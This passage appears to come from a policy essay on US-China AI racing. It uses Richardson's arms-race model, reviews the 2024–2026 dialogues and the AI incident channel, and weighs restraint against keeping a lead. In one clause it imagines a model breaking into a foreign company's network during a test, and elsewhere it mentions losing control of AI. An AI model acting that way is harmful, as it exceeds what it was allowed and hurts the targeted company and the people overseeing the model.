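In Richardson's model, a country holds back when it reduces g, its motive for arming regardless of its rival. In the earlier case where k and l are both 0.2, both countries settle at 50. If the first country cuts g from 10 to 7, it settles at 40 and its rival at 45. The rival arms less because it has less to react to, even though it has promised nothing.

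The table shows the same cut with weaker and stronger reactions. In the first row, the rival does not react and spends 50 entirely for its own reasons.

| Reactions | Both start at | First country settles at | Rival settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first country reacts (k = 0.2, l = 0) | 50 | 42.5 | 50 |
| Both react (k = l = 0.2) | 50 | 40 | 45 |
| Both react more strongly (k = l = 0.3) | 100 | 83 | 87 |

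Strong reactions make racing worse, since both countries start at 100 instead of 50, but they also make restraint more rewarding. When one country cuts back, its rival comes down by 13 units in the last row and by 5 in the row above. If the rival hardly reacts, a country can build more without provoking it but gains no concession by cutting back.

So the claim that China will match everything the United States builds is inconsistent with the claim that it would ignore an American cut, unless China reacts differently to increases and cuts. It may well do so, because armies keep the weapons and staff they already have, officials suspect that a rival's cut is a trick, and a ministry that has won a bigger budget will fight to keep it. Suppose l is 0.2 when the first country builds up but only 0.05 when it cuts back. The same cut then lowers the first country to 42 and its rival to 49, while an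 equal increase in g would still raise them to 60 and 55.

In an escalating race, a small cut slows the build-up but doesn't stop it. If k and l are both 0.5, for example, the build-up will continue even if the first country lowers g to 7. That country would have to react less strongly to its rival, bringing k below 0.32, before the race could settle. In practice, that might mean setting budgets by what the country needs rather than by what its rival has announced.

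One country's restraint has sometimes led a rival to follow quickly. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons without waiting for a treaty. Eight days later, Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar Soviet cuts. But the Soviet Union was collapsing, and both governments worried about losing track of those weapons, so Gorbachev had good reasons to cut anyway. A more confident rival might have taken longer or done nothing.

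### Choosing a remedy that fits the cause

Governments that compete for investment or power need an agreement that binds their rivals too. EU state aid rules, for example, limit how much members can spend to win companies from each other. Without something similar, a government that stops subsidising data centres may only push them into a neighbouring country. The agreement also has to cover the policies that rivals react to. China has reacted much more to American chip controls than to American spending on data centres, so cancelling a few data centres would probably win few concessions from Beijing. Relaxing the controls might win more, for example on minerals, but it would also give Chinese developers more computing power.

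Emulation makes leading by example more useful. If governments copied Britain's AI safety institute because a respected country had one, the next good institution may spread without a treaty, and so may a bad one. But governments can create an institute with the same name and not give it the budget to do the same work. An organisation that wants testing to spread should therefore track how many models each institute has tested rather than how many institutes exist.

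Where governments learn from each other, the best policy is to publish results, including failures. Hardly anyone has measured what AI strategies achieve, so even a few honest evaluations would be valuable. If Britain showed that testing a model before release caught a serious fault and delayed the release by two weeks, that would be a better reason for other governments to require tests than any declaration.

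Foreign concessions work poorly if the causes of racing are domestic, because they cannot remove domestic motives. An American company that uses China to argue for faster data centre permits will still want those permits after a treaty with China. In that case the remedies are ordinary ones, such as asking officials for the evidence behind claims about a rival and disclosing which companies paid for those claims.

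Mistaking one cause for another can do harm. If a government mistakes a domestic boom for a foreign threat, it may start a race where none existed. It may also dismiss a real rival as something lobbyists made up, cut back, and find that other countries do not do the same.

### What has happened so far between Washington and Beijing

On 16 November 2024, President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already made such a commitment in 2022, and in May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to match it. China therefore appears to have responded to American restraint after about two years.

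However, neither government seems to have wanted to hand the decision to a machine, so neither gave up anything it valued by agreeing. The statement also has no means of verification. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep to such a rule. They think automation might appeal to a weaker state that was losing ground, as it did to the Soviet Union, which built a system known as "dead hand" to help it retaliate even if its leaders were dead.

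Broader talks on AI have started slowly. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024, but no second round followed before Biden left office. In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to try again. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026) reports former American officials' view that the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That is a sensible reason to talk, but even a government racing as hard as possible can have that reason.

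That September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, *Bessent*, Associated Press, 2026). Chinese officials later said the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI during those trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). After Xi's visit to Washington a few days later, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents.

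Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the White House did not define "incident". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other. The channel might cover a model that breaks into a foreign company's network during a test, or only something close to war. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

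The next exchange was due in November. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post from a social media account linked to Chinese state television, lists what it might cover:

- a shared way to classify risks, including what counts as a serious loss of control
- which incidents each side must report, how quickly, and what happens if it doesn't
- a place for AI in wider exchanges, with more countries taking part

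These are the right details to settle, since a hotline is of little use if the two sides disagree about when to use it. On 11 November, Bessent said the governments were still setting up the channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that the dialogue would let the two sides compare how they test advanced models before release, but involved no commitment to slow development.

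It is unconfirmed whether the November exchange took place. In October, when a reporter asked for a date, China's foreign ministry referred the question to another department, according to 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. On 24 November, a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the exchange as set for that month. The exchange may have taken place without being announced yet, as China's commerce ministry disclosed the September dialogue only some days after it happened.

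The leaders did meet in the meantime, in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump told other leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports. Three days earlier, his administration had tightened its chip controls again.

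The agreement is a step towards managing accidents, but it is not restraint, because neither country has agreed to build less or to test more. People compare it to the Cold War hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. That hotline did not bring restraint either, and the Soviet nuclear stockpile kept growing until the mid-1980s. It could still have been worth having, since its purpose was to prevent a war by mistake.

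*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the American and Chinese governments need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that experts see the best prospects for cooperation in shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity, though American accusations of AI theft add to the mistrust. Neither government has yet cut its AI effort at a real disadvantage to itself and waited to see what the other did, so nobody knows how either would respond to such a cut.

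### Restraint or a lead first

Rendall and colleagues argue that racing to superintelligence exposes the United States to three dangers. It might lose the race. It might provoke a war, because a rival that expects AI to neutralise its nuclear weapons has a reason to attack before that happens. Or the winner might lose control of the AI, which would be a disaster for both sides. They want the United States to improve safety, on its own and with others, and to avoid provoking a race that China does not yet seem determined to run.

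The first argument for keeping a lead is that China may race anyway. Trump has resisted calls to slow down because he says it would help China catch up, and in the stag hunt, holding back alone is the worst outcome. A lead can also let the leader take more precautions, as Aschenbrenner argued. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader can maintain a safety level of Δ/e, so doubling the lead doubles that level, up to the maximum.

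The main objection is that some ways of gaining a lead also raise enmity, and under the same formula halving enmity is worth as much as doubling the lead. Suppose a country has a lead of 0.4 and enmity is 0.8, so it can maintain a safety level of 0.5. If restricting its rival's chips increases its lead to 0.5 but raises enmity to 1, it can still maintain only 0.5. Chip controls would make the leader safer only if they increased its lead proportionally more than they increased enmity, and nobody has measured either effect well enough to know whether they would.

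A lead also helps only if the leader spends it on safety, which Rendall and colleagues think Aschenbrenner takes for granted.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) use "restraint" to mean not using powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival, rather than slowing down AI development. They ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not make such threats even if it could. They want to prevent a rival from starting a war to stop American AI development, and they present this as a benefit to the United States, not a favour to its adversaries.

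They describe two obstacles. First, AI might give the United States so much power that today's penalties for breaking a promise would no longer matter. For example, if a government could gain 100 by dominating its rivals, a loss of reputation worth 10 would not stop it, and the rivals know this. An aggressive government could therefore pretend to be peaceful until it was strong enough. Second, governments change, so even if one president makes a promise sincerely, the next may not keep it.

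Uncertainty makes it easier for the United States to reassure China. Suppose Chinese officials see a 30 percent chance that AI could make any country dominant, a 40 percent chance that the United States would get there first, and a 50 percent chance that it would then threaten China's survival. The chance of all three is 6 percent. If American commitments reduced the last figure from 50 to 20 percent, the combined chance would fall to 2.4 percent. That might be enough to keep China from attacking, even though its officials would still have some doubts about American intentions.

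Patell and Guest consider public promises and stronger measures that would make aggression difficult or impossible, such as building limits into the AI's hardware or instructions. Some of these measures depend on technology that does not exist. Patell and Guest also point out that the United States has limited itself before, when it designed parts of its nuclear force for stability rather than for winning a war.

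An American government could follow this advice and keep its lead, so restraint and a lead conflict less than participants in the debate suggest. Rendall and colleagues would still object that reassuring China does nothing to prevent a hurried American company from losing control of its own AI. A promise backed only by a president's signature would also not reassure anyone for long, since Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI within hours of taking office.
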